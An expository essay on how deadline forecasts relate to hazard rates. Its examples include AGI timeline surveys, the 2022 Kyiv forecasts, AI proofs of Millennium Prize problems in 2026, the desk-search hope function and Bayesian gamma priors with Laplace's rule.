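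Even ordinary assumptions give different results. In *Bootstrapping default probability curves*, Luo compares three ways of filling in the curve between the maturities of credit contracts. The first assumes a constant hazard rate between maturities, the second assumes that equal periods have equal probabilities of default, and the third interpolates the contracts' premiums. Spreading the invented forecaster's 30% evenly, at six percentage points a year, corresponds to the second method.

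| Assumption for 2030–2034 | F at the end of 2031 | Hazard in 2030 | Hazard in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Equal probability each year | 42% | 9.0% | 14.0% |

The two cumulative curves are never more than about two percentage points apart, but one hazard curve is flat and the other rises by more than half. *Affine term structure models* likewise found, in the Ford example, that changing the assumed shape of the hazard between contracts made very little difference to the survival curve. Readers can therefore usually estimate the probability for an intermediate date using whichever assumption is convenient, but they can't tell from the forecasts at the two ends of a window whether the risk is rising or falling within it.

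Cousin and Niang are more worried about the gaps. They calculate the range of curves that fit a set of market prices without implying a negative probability, and conclude that the choice of curve can involve considerable uncertainty. This is consistent with the Ford result, which came from comparing only two well-behaved shapes.

Assuming a constant hazard has worked fairly well for near-term forecasts. Fan and colleagues used this assumption to estimate the probability of an event within the next seven days from all the Polymarket contracts on that event. They compared the estimate with the price of the first contract to expire at least seven days ahead. The estimate from the full set had a Brier score of 0.033, against 0.062 for the single price. Part of the gap arises because the single contract may expire well after the seven days, so its price includes the risk from the extra days. But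 the estimate from the full set was also better at ranking weeks by risk. With warning thresholds set so that each method detected half of the events, 26.5% of the warnings from the full set were correct, compared with 21.1% from the single price. A machine-learning model with access to the full set did no better than the constant-hazard formula.

Fan and colleagues also tested how much better market prices predicted the event's timing than a constant daily hazard would have. On days when traders gave the event less than a 20% chance, the prices predicted its date less accurately than the constant hazard.

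### Hazard rates in forecasts of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecasts come from the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their quartiles for its arrival, assuming it comes before then, were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying 25%, 50% and 75% by that 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the 80% is a fourth deadline forecast. The procedure works on these four forecasts if we treat them as one person's views.

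The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts in 2022 from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had been accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered it, and Rose Hadshar reported the medians in a summary written with the organisers.

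| Forecasters | Window | Probability by its end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | To 2039 | 20% | 1.6% a year |
| | 2040–2050 | 40% | 2.6% a year |
| | 2051–2065 | 60% | 2.7% a year |
| | 2066–2099 | 80% | 2.0% a year |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | To 2030 | 1.0% | 0.1% a year |
| | 2031–2050 | 20.5% | 1.1% a year |
| | 2051–2100 | 74.8% | 2.3% a year |
| XPT experts, 2022 | To 2030 | 3.0% | 0.4% a year |
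| | 2031–2050 | 45.5% | 2.9% a year |
| | 2051–2100 | 85.0% | 2.6% a year |

(These rates assume that each date means the end of the named year, except that "before 2100" means by the end of 2099.)

The XPT superforecasters' curve rises steeply. They saw almost no chance of AGI in the 2020s and put most of the probability after 2050. Their forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so they are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

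The LEAP curve is much flatter, with a hazard between 1.6% and 2.7% a year for more than seven decades. It rises after 2039 and dips slightly after 2065. Such a flat curve is hard to reconcile with the argument that the next few years are unusually important. The rough numbers from 80,000 Hours give a hazard up to 2029 that is about ten times the LEAP rate. Some of the difference may reflect newer information, because the LEAP survey closed five months before AI systems solved hundreds of major mathematical problems in October 2026. The two sources also define the event differently.

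LEAP's superforecasters gave the same 80% as the experts, but their median year was 2047 instead of 2050. Their forecast implies an average hazard of 2.4% a year up to the median and 2.1% a year from then until 2100. The corresponding figures for the experts, using their own median, are 2.1% and 2.2%. The three-year difference in medians therefore reflects very little disagreement about the yearly risk.

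The late part of the LEAP curve depends heavily on the 80%. If that answer had been 90% with the same quartiles, the hazard would have been about 3.5% a year both in 2051–2065 and afterwards, and the dip would have disappeared. Leaving out the 80% would give successive hazards of 2.1%, 3.7% and 4.6% a year up to 2065. After that, the hazard would grow without limit as 2100 approached, because the quartiles are conditional on the event happening by then.

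### Why a group's hazard curve may belong to nobody

Suppose three people forecast the same event on 1 January 2027, with deadlines at the end of 2035 and the end of 2050.

| Forecaster | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2050 | Hazard rate, 2036–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 80% | 10.0% a year |
| Ben | 30% | 35% | 0.5% a year |
| Carla | 20% | 25% | 0.4% a year |
| Median of the forecasts | 20% | 35% | 1.4% a year |

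The median for 2035 is Carla's answer and the median for 2050 is Ben's. Together they imply a hazard rate of 1.4% a year between those dates, which nobody in the group believes. It is about three times the rate that Carla and Ben each believe, and a seventh of the rate that Anna believes.

Averaging the probabilities causes a different distortion. If half of a group expects a constant hazard of 20% a year and the other half a constant 2%, the hazard implied by their average forecast starts at 11% and falls to about 4.6% after ten years. A reader would conclude that the group expects the risk to decline, although every member expects it to stay the same. The mathematics is the same as for a chance of "never", with the 2% group in place of the cured patients. The flat LEAP curve could similarly be an average of some experts who expect a peak around 2030 and others who expect almost nothing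 before 2050, but checking this would require the individual answers.

The problem gets worse when the group's membership changes between questions. In a follow-up survey after the XPT, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070. Those among them who had answered the tournament question, at most 31 people, had given medians of 21% by 2050 and 74.9% by 2100. Joining these medians into one curve would produce a negative hazard between 2050 and 2070. This is not evidence that any individual was inconsistent, because most of the 78 had not answered the earlier question and the follow-up survey defined AGI differently, as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The follow-up also offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion between forecasters, as Hadshar notes.

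## Why a deadline forecast falls when nothing happens

The invented forecaster's 30% for the end of 2029 includes a 10% chance that the breakthrough comes in 2027. If 2027 passes without it, that chance is gone, so the forecaster should lower the probability for the same deadline, even after learning nothing else all year. This drop is called time decay, and the forecaster can calculate its size in advance from the cumulative curve.

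### The formula for time decay

Let D be the deadline, and let s be an earlier date by which the event has not happened. The event can now meet the deadline only by arriving between s and D. The original curve gave that window a probability of F(D) − F(s), and it gave a probability of 1 − F(s) to the event not having happened by s. The new forecast is the first number divided by the second:

P(T ≤ D | T > s) = (F(D) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

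If the event doesn't happen in 2027, the probability that it happens by the end of 2029 falls to (30 − 10)/90, or 22.2%, and the probability that it happens by the end of 2034 falls to (60 − 10)/90, or 55.6%. The table continues the calculation for two more years without the event, assuming a constant hazard within 2028–2029.

| Date of forecast | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|
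| 1 January 2027 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 January 2028 | 22.2% | 55.6% |
| 1 January 2029 | 11.8% | 49.6% |
| 1 January 2030 | 0% | 42.9% |

The same year without the event lowers the forecast for the 2029 deadline by 7.8 points and the forecast for the 2034 deadline by only 4.4. The forecaster has to divide the 10 points assigned to 2027 among the remaining outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so each probability grows by a ninth. The probability for 2028–2029 rises from 20% to 22.2%, for 2030–2034 from 30% to 33.3%, and for "later or never" from 40% to 44.4%. The forecast for the 2034 deadline regains more of the 10 points because more of the remaining probability falls before that deadline.

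If the original curve included uncertainty about the hazard, the formula needs no extra correction for what forecasters learn about the hazard from a year without the event.

### Falling on most days without being wrong

If a forecaster can see that the forecast will probably fall to 22.2% in a year, giving a higher number now looks like a mistake.

The reason is that the forecast will be 22.2% only if the breakthrough stays away. There is a 10% chance that it comes in 2027, in which case the forecast goes to 100%. The average of the two possibilities is today's number:

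10% × 100% + 90% × 22.2% = 30%.

A sequence of forecasts whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. The decay formula produces one whatever the shape of the curve, because the chance of a quiet period cancels the denominator:

F(s) × 1 + (1 − F(s)) × (F(D) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)) = F(D).

A martingale forecast has an expected change of zero, but it can still be more likely to fall than to rise. Here it has a 90% chance of falling 7.8 points and a 10% chance of rising 70 points. Weighted by probability, each change is about seven points, so they cancel out. The imbalance is greater over a single day. At the start of 2027, the forecast for the end of 2029 should fall by about 0.02 points a day, with a roughly 1 in 3,500 chance each day that it rises by 70 points instead.

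A forecaster who planned to drop to 15% after a quiet 2027 would be making an error. The average would then be 10% + 90% × 15%, or 23.5%, so either the 30% is too high today or the 15% will be too low next year. An observer could point out this predictable revision in January 2027 without knowing anything about the technology.

### The Kyiv forecast of 2022

The puzzle became well known among forecasters during the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the Metaculus forecast for Kyiv falling to Russian forces by April had dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks, declining almost every day. He argued that a share price would not fall for twenty days in a row, because investors would notice the trend around the tenth day and end it by betting on a further fall.

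Alexander first suspected that the pattern came from how Metaculus combines forecasts. If many people had said 80% at the start and never updated their forecasts, each newcomer who said 10% would lower the average a little. But a related market on Polymarket, where prices do not contain old forecasts in this way, showed the same pattern. He then considered four other explanations: a run of independent good luck for Ukraine, a slow accumulation of evidence that Russia was weak, forecasters who changed their minds too slowly, and Ukrainian propaganda that swayed forecasters a bit more each day.

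A reader's reply, which Alexander added to the post, compared the question to asking whether a single nucleus of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, will have decayed by 1 April. The probability falls roughly in a straight line while the nucleus survives, and jumps to 100% if it decays. Nobody can profit from this pattern on average. A trader who bet against the fall of Kyiv would have made a little money on most days, but risked losing a lot if the city fell.

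The reply explains how such a decline can be rational, and Alexander's figures allow a rough check of whether it explains this particular decline. The middle column below shows what the 28 February forecasts would have become two weeks later through time decay alone, assuming a constant hazard.

| Question | 28 February | 14 March, time decay only | 14 March, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by 1 April | 69% | 48% | 14% |
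| Zelensky is no longer president on 22 April | 63% | 52% | 20% |
| Three of six big cities fall by 1 June | 71% | 65% | 70% |

Time decay accounts for about 21 of the 55 points that the Kyiv forecast lost. It could account for all 55 only if forecasters had put 64 of their original 69 points on the first two weeks. Some of them may have expected a collapse within days, but they are unlikely to have thought the city almost safe after that. A good part of the fall must have been a response to how badly the Russian advance was going. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports that the forecast fell from 14% to 2% over the following week. A constant hazard would have lowered it only to about 9%, so a good part of that fall must have had the same cause.

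So slow updating may still explain part of the decline. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for it more widely, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to see whether a rise one day tended to precede another rise the next. In a martingale, yesterday's change doesn't help predict the average change today. Across the whole sample, rises tended to precede falls, apparently because forecasts on questions with few forecasters jump around and then settle back. The busiest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but this had disappeared after two days. The paper presents the result as good news for Metaculus, but expresses little confidence that it applies to any particular question.

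Data for a test like this must include the final jump to 100%, because a record that stops the day before the event contains all the small falls but not the rise that balances them. Analysts also have to measure changes in probability rather than in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which many prefer. Log-odds are not a martingale even when the probabilities are. Suppose a forecast of 20% is equally likely to become 10% or 30%. The average probability stays at 20%, but the average log-odds falls from −1.39 to −1.52, so a consistent forecaster would appear to drift downwards.

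### How the path depends on the hazard

A commenter on the same analysis gives a simple example of a constant hazard. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and the question is whether a zero will come up within ten days. The probability starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls after each roll, to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%.

The steps grow from four points at the start to ten at the end, although the risk on each day is the same. The cumulative hazard from the previous section shows why. If p(t) is the forecast at time t for a deadline D, the probability of missing the deadline is

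1 − p(t) = exp(−(H(D) − H(t))).

Taking the slope of both sides gives the speed at which the forecast falls:

rate of fall = h(t) × (1 − p(t)).

Under a constant hazard, the forecast therefore falls faster as it gets lower. If it starts low, 1 − p(t) is always close to 1 and the forecast falls in nearly a straight line.

When the hazard changes over time, the path can look very different. Suppose three people all give an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2034. One thinks that the danger is greatest now and will fade, one thinks that it is constant, and one thinks that it is small now and will grow. (In the table, the cumulative hazard grows with the square root of time for the first person and with its cube for the third.)

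| After no event by 1 January | Front-loaded hazard | Constant hazard | Back-loaded hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2029 | 37% | 50% | 59% |
| 2031 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| 2033 | 12% | 20% | 41% |
| 2034 | 6% | 11% | 26% |

All three are consistent. After four quiet years, the third person's forecast has fallen by only five points, which may look stubborn, while the first person's has fallen by more than half, which may look fickle. An observer would need to know what they forecast for the dates in between before criticising either of them.

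The Polymarket prices for a US strike on Iran were front-loaded, at 63% by the end of March 2026 and 75% by the end of the year. If March had ended without a strike, the decay formula would have lowered the end-of-year forecast to (75 − 63)/(100 − 63), or 32%. The forecast would have fallen 43 points between 21 February and the end of March, then the remaining 32 points over the next nine months if there was still no strike.

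The hazard is back-loaded when a stockpile has to grow to reach a threshold. A country with 160 nuclear warheads that adds a few each year will not have 200 next month, so a quiet month should barely change the forecast that it will reach 200 within ten years. In other cases, opposite trends roughly cancel. An ageing ruler becomes more likely to die in office every year, while the danger from a recent failed war fades, so a constant hazard may describe the ruler's overall risk of leaving office well enough.

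### Forecasts that stay level or rise

The forecast for a scheduled event does not decay with time, because F(s) is zero until the scheduled day. A candidate with a 60% chance of winning next November's election should stay at 60% until there is news about the candidates.

That news can still be more likely to move the forecast in one direction than the other. Suppose the next poll has a two-thirds chance of confirming the candidate's lead, which would raise the forecast to 63%, and a one-third chance of contradicting it, which would lower the forecast to 54%. The average is still the current forecast of 60%, but a rise is twice as likely as a fall. Over the whole campaign, the forecast has a 60% chance of ending at 100% and a 40% chance of ending at zero. A steady climb is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster has been too slow to update, even without a deadline effect.

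Unlike a deadline forecast, a forecast that something will last until a date rises when nothing happens. The invented forecaster gives a 70% chance that there will still be no breakthrough at the end of 2029, and if 2027 passes without one, this rises to 70/90, or 77.8%. In Alexander's list, the forecast that Vladimir Putin would still be president the following February rose from 71% to 80% in the two weeks to 14 March 2022. Under a constant hazard, the passage of time would have added only about one of those nine points, because two weeks is a small part of a year.

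Takeovers show the same pattern in share prices. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a hypothetical company whose shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200 per share. The price jumps to $170, then rises gradually to $200 as the completion date approaches. If a failed deal would send the shares back to $100, and interest is negligible, a price of $170 implies a 70% chance of completion. The gradual rise compensates shareholders for the risk that the deal collapses and they lose $70 or more per share in one day.

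When a question asks which of two events will come first, the forecast can rise or fall as time passes. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and 230 forecasters put the chance that AI would beat human mathematicians to the next of these famous problems at 38%. If both sides had constant hazards and no time limit, the forecast would be AI's share of the total hazard, and years without a solution would not change it. If AI's hazard was growing and the mathematicians' hazard was not, each year without a solution would have raised the forecast.

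### When people expect a warning first

"Nothing happens" can mean just that the event has not occurred, or also that no sign of it has appeared. The decay formula accounts only for the event not having occurred, and a lack of signs can lower the forecast much further.

Suppose the invented forecaster thinks a working prototype may appear before the full breakthrough. The forecaster gives a 13.5% probability that a prototype will appear in 2027 without the breakthrough, in which case the forecast for the end of 2029 will rise to 80%. The martingale property then determines the forecast if neither appears in 2027.

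| What happens in 2027 | Probability | Forecast for the end of 2029, on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough | 10% | 100% |
| A prototype, but no breakthrough | 13.5% | 80% |
| Neither | 76.5% | 12% |

The average is still 30%, but a completely quiet year now lowers the forecast to 12%, compared with 22.2% under the decay formula. The formula is still correct, because 22.2% is the probability-weighted average of the last two rows. It is the right forecast for someone who knows there has been no breakthrough but hasn't heard whether there is a prototype.

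A forecast can fall to zero before the deadline if a warning sign is missing. If a power station takes at least four years to build and nobody has started, the chance that it will be running within three years is zero. When warning signs do appear, they raise the forecast early, so it rises less when the event itself happens. In the prototype example, a breakthrough after the prototype would add only 20 percentage points.

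This probably explains some of the drop in the Kyiv forecast that time decay doesn't. An army seldom captures a large city without first surrounding it or fighting its way in, and either would have been visible for days before the capture. Each day without such signs was therefore evidence that capture was less likely in the following week too, so it was reasonable for the forecast to fall faster than it would under a constant hazard.

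### Forecasts that update themselves

Lowering a forecast a little every week is tedious, and most people who make a forecast do not return to it that often. Instead of a single number, a forecaster could submit a conditional prediction curve, which gives the forecast for every later date on the assumption that the event has not happened by then. For a deadline D and a forecast made on date s, the curve at a later date t is

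pₛ(t) = P(T ≤ D | information at s, T > t).

The forecast then follows this curve until the forecaster returns with news and submits another one. If the forecaster is willing to assume a constant hazard, a website could draw the whole curve from one number, using

pₛ(t) = 1 − (1 − pₛ(s))^((D − t)/(D − s)).

If the event doesn't happen in 2027, this method lowers the invented forecaster's 30% probability by the end of 2029 to 21.2%, one percentage point below the figure from the full set of forecasts. A forecaster who expects the hazard to be higher early or late in the period could give a second probability for an earlier deadline, or adjust the curve by eye.

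The benefit would be greatest when a website combines forecasts of different ages, as Alexander first suspected Metaculus was doing. Suppose one person forecast 69% for Kyiv on 28 February and never updated it, and another forecast 14% on 14 March. Their simple average is about 42%. Moving the first forecast along its constant-hazard curve lowers it to 48% and the average to 31%. The older forecast still doesn't reflect two weeks of war news, but it no longer includes the chance of the event happening on days that have already passed.

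The curves have drawbacks. Questions about deadlines, fixed dates and races between two events each need a different model, and casual users may not want to think about hazards. An automatic curve also falls too slowly when an event should have warning signs and none have appeared. It would leave the invented forecaster at about 22%, while someone who knew from the news that there was no prototype should be at 12%.

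### A jump that did come: AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by each of three deadlines.

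| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

If the medians were one person's forecasts, reaching the end of 2027 without the event would have lowered that person's probability to 11% for the 2030 deadline and 56% for the 2040 deadline.

A stricter question on Metaculus did show such a decline. It requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In January 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) showed a 39% chance of this before 2030. By June 2026, Metaculus showed 27%. It would be easy to conclude that forecasters had lost faith in AI mathematics, but a constant hazard would have taken the forecast down to 30% without any change of view. (There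 were only 14 forecasters at the first date and 17 at the second, so one or two newcomers could account for the rest.)

The event arrived on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. For a question about the first solution, the arrival time was therefore 8 September, although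 the Riemann hypothesis was the more famous problem.

If the event is an AI finding a proof, the forecasts for all three deadlines went to 100% on that day. LEAP's question is narrower. It requires credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and a panel of five mathematicians must judge whether any AI assistance was substantial. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland took this to mean recognition under the prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

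On Mayland's reading, the proofs of 2026 make recognition by 2030 much more likely, but recognition by the 2027 deadline is still almost impossible. In that case the proofs are a warning sign, like the prototype, and the jump to 100% is still to come. On a looser reading, one could argue that Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) is already the kind of report the question requires. It welcomes the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified", though it also defends the unhurried pace of the institute's own evaluation.

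The jump alone does not show that the median expert was wrong. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and when they do, the forecast has to rise sharply. Choosing this question for its dramatic outcome also leaves out the 10% forecasts for events that never happened. With ten such forecasts on unrelated questions, the chance that at least one of the events happens is 65%.

The outcome can shift the balance between forecasters who disagreed. If an AI finds a proof in 2027, an expert who gave 20% for that year had assigned the event nearly seven times the probability of one who gave 3%. By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply the odds in favour of the first expert's view by about seven. That is a large shift, but it would not persuade an observer who started at a hundred to one against that view.

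The panel gets no separate credit for its 60% forecast for 2040, because the same proof settled all three deadlines. Navier–Stokes and Riemann also do not count as two independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in AI probably explains both.

The experts' reasons offer a sharper test than their numbers, because different reasons could lead to the same 3%. Murphy and colleagues quote a mathematician who thought that the AI of 2025 could not do this sort of creative work at all and saw no sign that its pattern matching extended that far. Others gave low figures because of the two-year rule. The proofs are strong evidence against doubts about how soon AI could do such work, but hardly any evidence against the reasoning based on the rule.

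A sudden jump also doesn't show that the earlier forecast was bad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If 2035 was the median and the hazard was constant, those forecasters gave the following week a chance of about 1 in 650. But an unscheduled event with a correct median of nine years away would also have a tiny probability in the week it came. An AI had solved another Millennium problem ten weeks before. If the forecasters barely moved their date after that, they can be better criticized for ignoring that evidence, which would have been an error even if the Riemann hypothesis had remained unproved.

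## What continued non-occurrence teaches

A year without the event leaves less time before the deadline, and it may also change the forecaster's beliefs about the hazard in the remaining years. The decay formula accounts for both effects together, but separating them explains why, after the same year without the event, one person should expect a longer wait than before and another a shorter one.

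### A letter that may not be in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a person looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. The person opens the drawers one by one and finds each empty.

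Every drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a page on a mathematics website, treats "somewhere else" as two more drawers that happen to be locked, which makes ten equally likely places. After n empty drawers, 10 − n places remain, and the person can still open 8 − n of them. This gives

P(letter is in the desk) = (8 − n)/(10 − n),

P(letter is in the next drawer) = 1/(10 − n).

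As the search goes on, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls, but the probability that it is in the next drawer rises. Each empty drawer is evidence that the letter is elsewhere, but it also means the remaining probability is spread over fewer drawers. Falk and colleagues give the example of a geneticist whose dean had said he might call between 10 and 11 one morning. The geneticist was putting flies to sleep with ether, one bottle at a time, and had to examine each batch before it woke. By 10:30 he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, yet he was more nervous about starting another bottle, and both reactions were reasonable.

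The rise depends on never searching the same place twice. If a searcher forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time, she still has all eight to choose from after every failed search, so both probabilities fall.

| Empty drawers so far | In the desk, careful search | In the next drawer, careful search | In the desk, forgetful search | In the next drawer, forgetful search |
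|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

The professor's search combines a constant hazard with a chance that the letter will never be found. The careful search has a rising hazard, because a letter in the desk must be found by the eighth drawer.

### How people answer the desk problem

Falk and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high-school seniors in Massachusetts. In a second story with the same structure, a tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m., knowing that 60% of the city's routes still run and that a bus, if there is one, is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If no bus has come, the chance of one by midnight should fall to 56% at 11:35, 43% at 11:45 and 20% at 11:55.

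Each student answered one desk problem and one bus problem. One problem asked about the whole search and the other about the next step. One asked for numbers, while the other asked only whether the probability had gone up or down. Of the 61 students, 35 correctly said that the long-run probability fell, 27 correctly said that the short-run probability rose, and 12 got both directions right. No student gave three correct numbers on any numerical problem.

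About two thirds of the answers (81 of 122) came from holding one of the starting numbers fixed. In 43 of these, the student kept the overall chance that the letter was in the desk at 80%, even after seven empty drawers. In the other 38, the student kept the chance per drawer unchanged, which gives 70%, 40% and 10% for the desk instead of 78%, 67% and 33%. Both mistakes are easy to make with deadline forecasts. After a quiet 2027, the invented forecaster would make the first by leaving the 30% for the end of 2029 unchanged, and the second by subtracting the 10 points for 2027 to get 20%. The correct figure is 22.2%.

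Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics lessons are partly to blame. Students learn that earlier coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some of them apply this to searching a desk for a letter, where earlier failures do matter. One student wrote, "Finding empty drawers doesn't change probability that letter is in desk."

A picture of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped a lot. With this version, 18 of 54 new participants gave fully correct answers. In another group of 109, 44% were right about the desk and 67% about the next drawer. But none of these 163 people then solved the bus problem. The locked drawers have no obvious counterpart at a bus stop, where the equivalent would be a bus certain to come by 12:20 and a tourist who will leave at midnight.

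Later experiments found the same difficulty with simpler numbers. In *Waiting for the bus*, Teigen and Keren (2007) described a bus that leaves early on 10% of days and more than ten minutes late on another 10%. A passenger arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. The bus is then equally likely to have left early or to be more than ten minutes late, so the chance of still catching it is 50%, but most people answered 10% or 90%. These were exercises on paper, so they are better evidence of people's arithmetic than of when people would actually stop waiting.

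### Waiting for AI as a search

The writer Gwern, who put an annotated copy of the chapter online, applies it to the arrival of artificial intelligence, with years in place of drawers. Suppose that in 1956, when AI research began, someone gave human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within ten decades and thought each decade equally likely. After six decades without it, the chance that it will arrive by the original deadline has fallen to about 62%, but the chance that it will arrive in the next decade has almost doubled, from 8% to 15%. This person would therefore have reason to think AI more likely to come in the next ten years, whereas critics sometimes argue that decades of failed predictions show that it is not coming soon.

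The rise comes entirely from spreading the probability evenly over a fixed period. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, use a model that doesn't do this, and in which each year without AI lowers the estimated chance for the next. They suppose that a coin toss decides each year whether AI arrives, and that nobody knows how the coin is weighted. Fifty-six years without AI would be practically impossible if the yearly chance were 90%, and would have a probability of 0.3% if it were 10% and 57% if it were 1%. Those years are therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but they barely help to distinguish a typical wait of 200 years from one of 2 million.

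### A constant hazard of unknown size

The full calculation needs a prior, meaning the probabilities that a forecaster gives to different hazard rates before the waiting starts. A convenient choice for a constant hazard λ is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) · exp(−bλ).

The prior's average is a/b. A forecaster with this prior has roughly as much information as someone who has watched for b years and seen the event a times.

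If the hazard is λ, the probability of t quiet years is exp(−λt). By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior by this probability, which gives

λ^(a−1) · exp(−(b + t)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. The average hazard has therefore fallen from a/b to a/(b + t), and the probability of no event for a further u years is

((b + t)/(b + t + u))^a.

The hazard is constant in this model, but the estimate of it falls because a year without the event is less likely under a high hazard than under a low one. Each such year multiplies the weight on a 20% hazard by 0.82 and the weight on a 2% hazard by 0.98, so belief shifts towards the low rates. At any moment, the estimate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the forecaster's beliefs about λ. If the forecaster is certain of the hazard, that variance is zero and the estimate stays the same.

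Two colleagues of the invented forecaster, Dana and Emil, illustrate both effects of a year without the breakthrough. They also give it a 10% chance of happening in 2027. Dana is certain that the chance is 10% every year. Emil thinks the hazard is constant but is unsure how high it is, and his prior has a = 1 and b = 9.

| Forecast | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Made on 1 January 2027, for the next three years | 27.1% | 25.0% |
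| Made on 1 January 2028, for the next three years | 27.1% | 23.1% |
| Made on 1 January 2028, for the end of 2029 | 19.0% | 16.7% |

The first two rows cover windows of equal length, so Emil's forecast falls 1.9 points between them only because of what he has learned about the hazard. It then falls further, to 16.7%, because two years are left instead of three. Dana's forecast falls only because less time is left. Emil gets the same 16.7% by applying the decay formula to his original curve, without subtracting anything more for learning.

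### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Under his rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n trials has a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening on the next one.

The rule is the gamma model with a = 1 and b = 1, if the trials are years. After n quiet years, the probability of another is (1 + n)/(2 + n), so the probability of the event is

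1 − (1 + n)/(2 + n) = 1/(n + 2).

With this prior, the event's yearly probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, which is how Laplace represented complete ignorance.

The table shows the rule's forecasts over ten years without the event, next to Emil's. The median time remaining is the number of years within which the event has a 50% chance of occurring. When a = 1, it is b + n.

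| Quiet years | Laplace's rule, next year | Laplace's rule, median time remaining | Emil, next year | Emil, median time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 year | 10% | 9 years |
| 1 | 33% | 2 years | 9.1% | 10 years |
| 2 | 25% | 3 years | 8.3% | 11 years |
| 5 | 14% | 6 years | 6.7% | 14 years |
| 10 | 8.3% | 11 years | 5.0% | 19 years |

Dana's figures would be 10% and about 6.6 years in every row. The estimate from Laplace's rule starts far above Emil's forecast and drops much faster. It halves after two quiet years, while Emil's takes ten, because a few quiet years give little new information to someone who already expected a long wait.

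The size of the update also depends on confidence in the starting estimate, which a controls. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, works through a case in which the first year's chance is 1 in 100 and the event doesn't occur in the next hundred years. In the gamma model's notation, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 with a = 1, to 1 in 1,100 with a = 0.1, and only to 1 in 110 with a = 10. Setting a = 10 would suit someone with many similar cases to go on, while a = 0.1 would suit someone who thinks the task must be either very easy or extremely hard.

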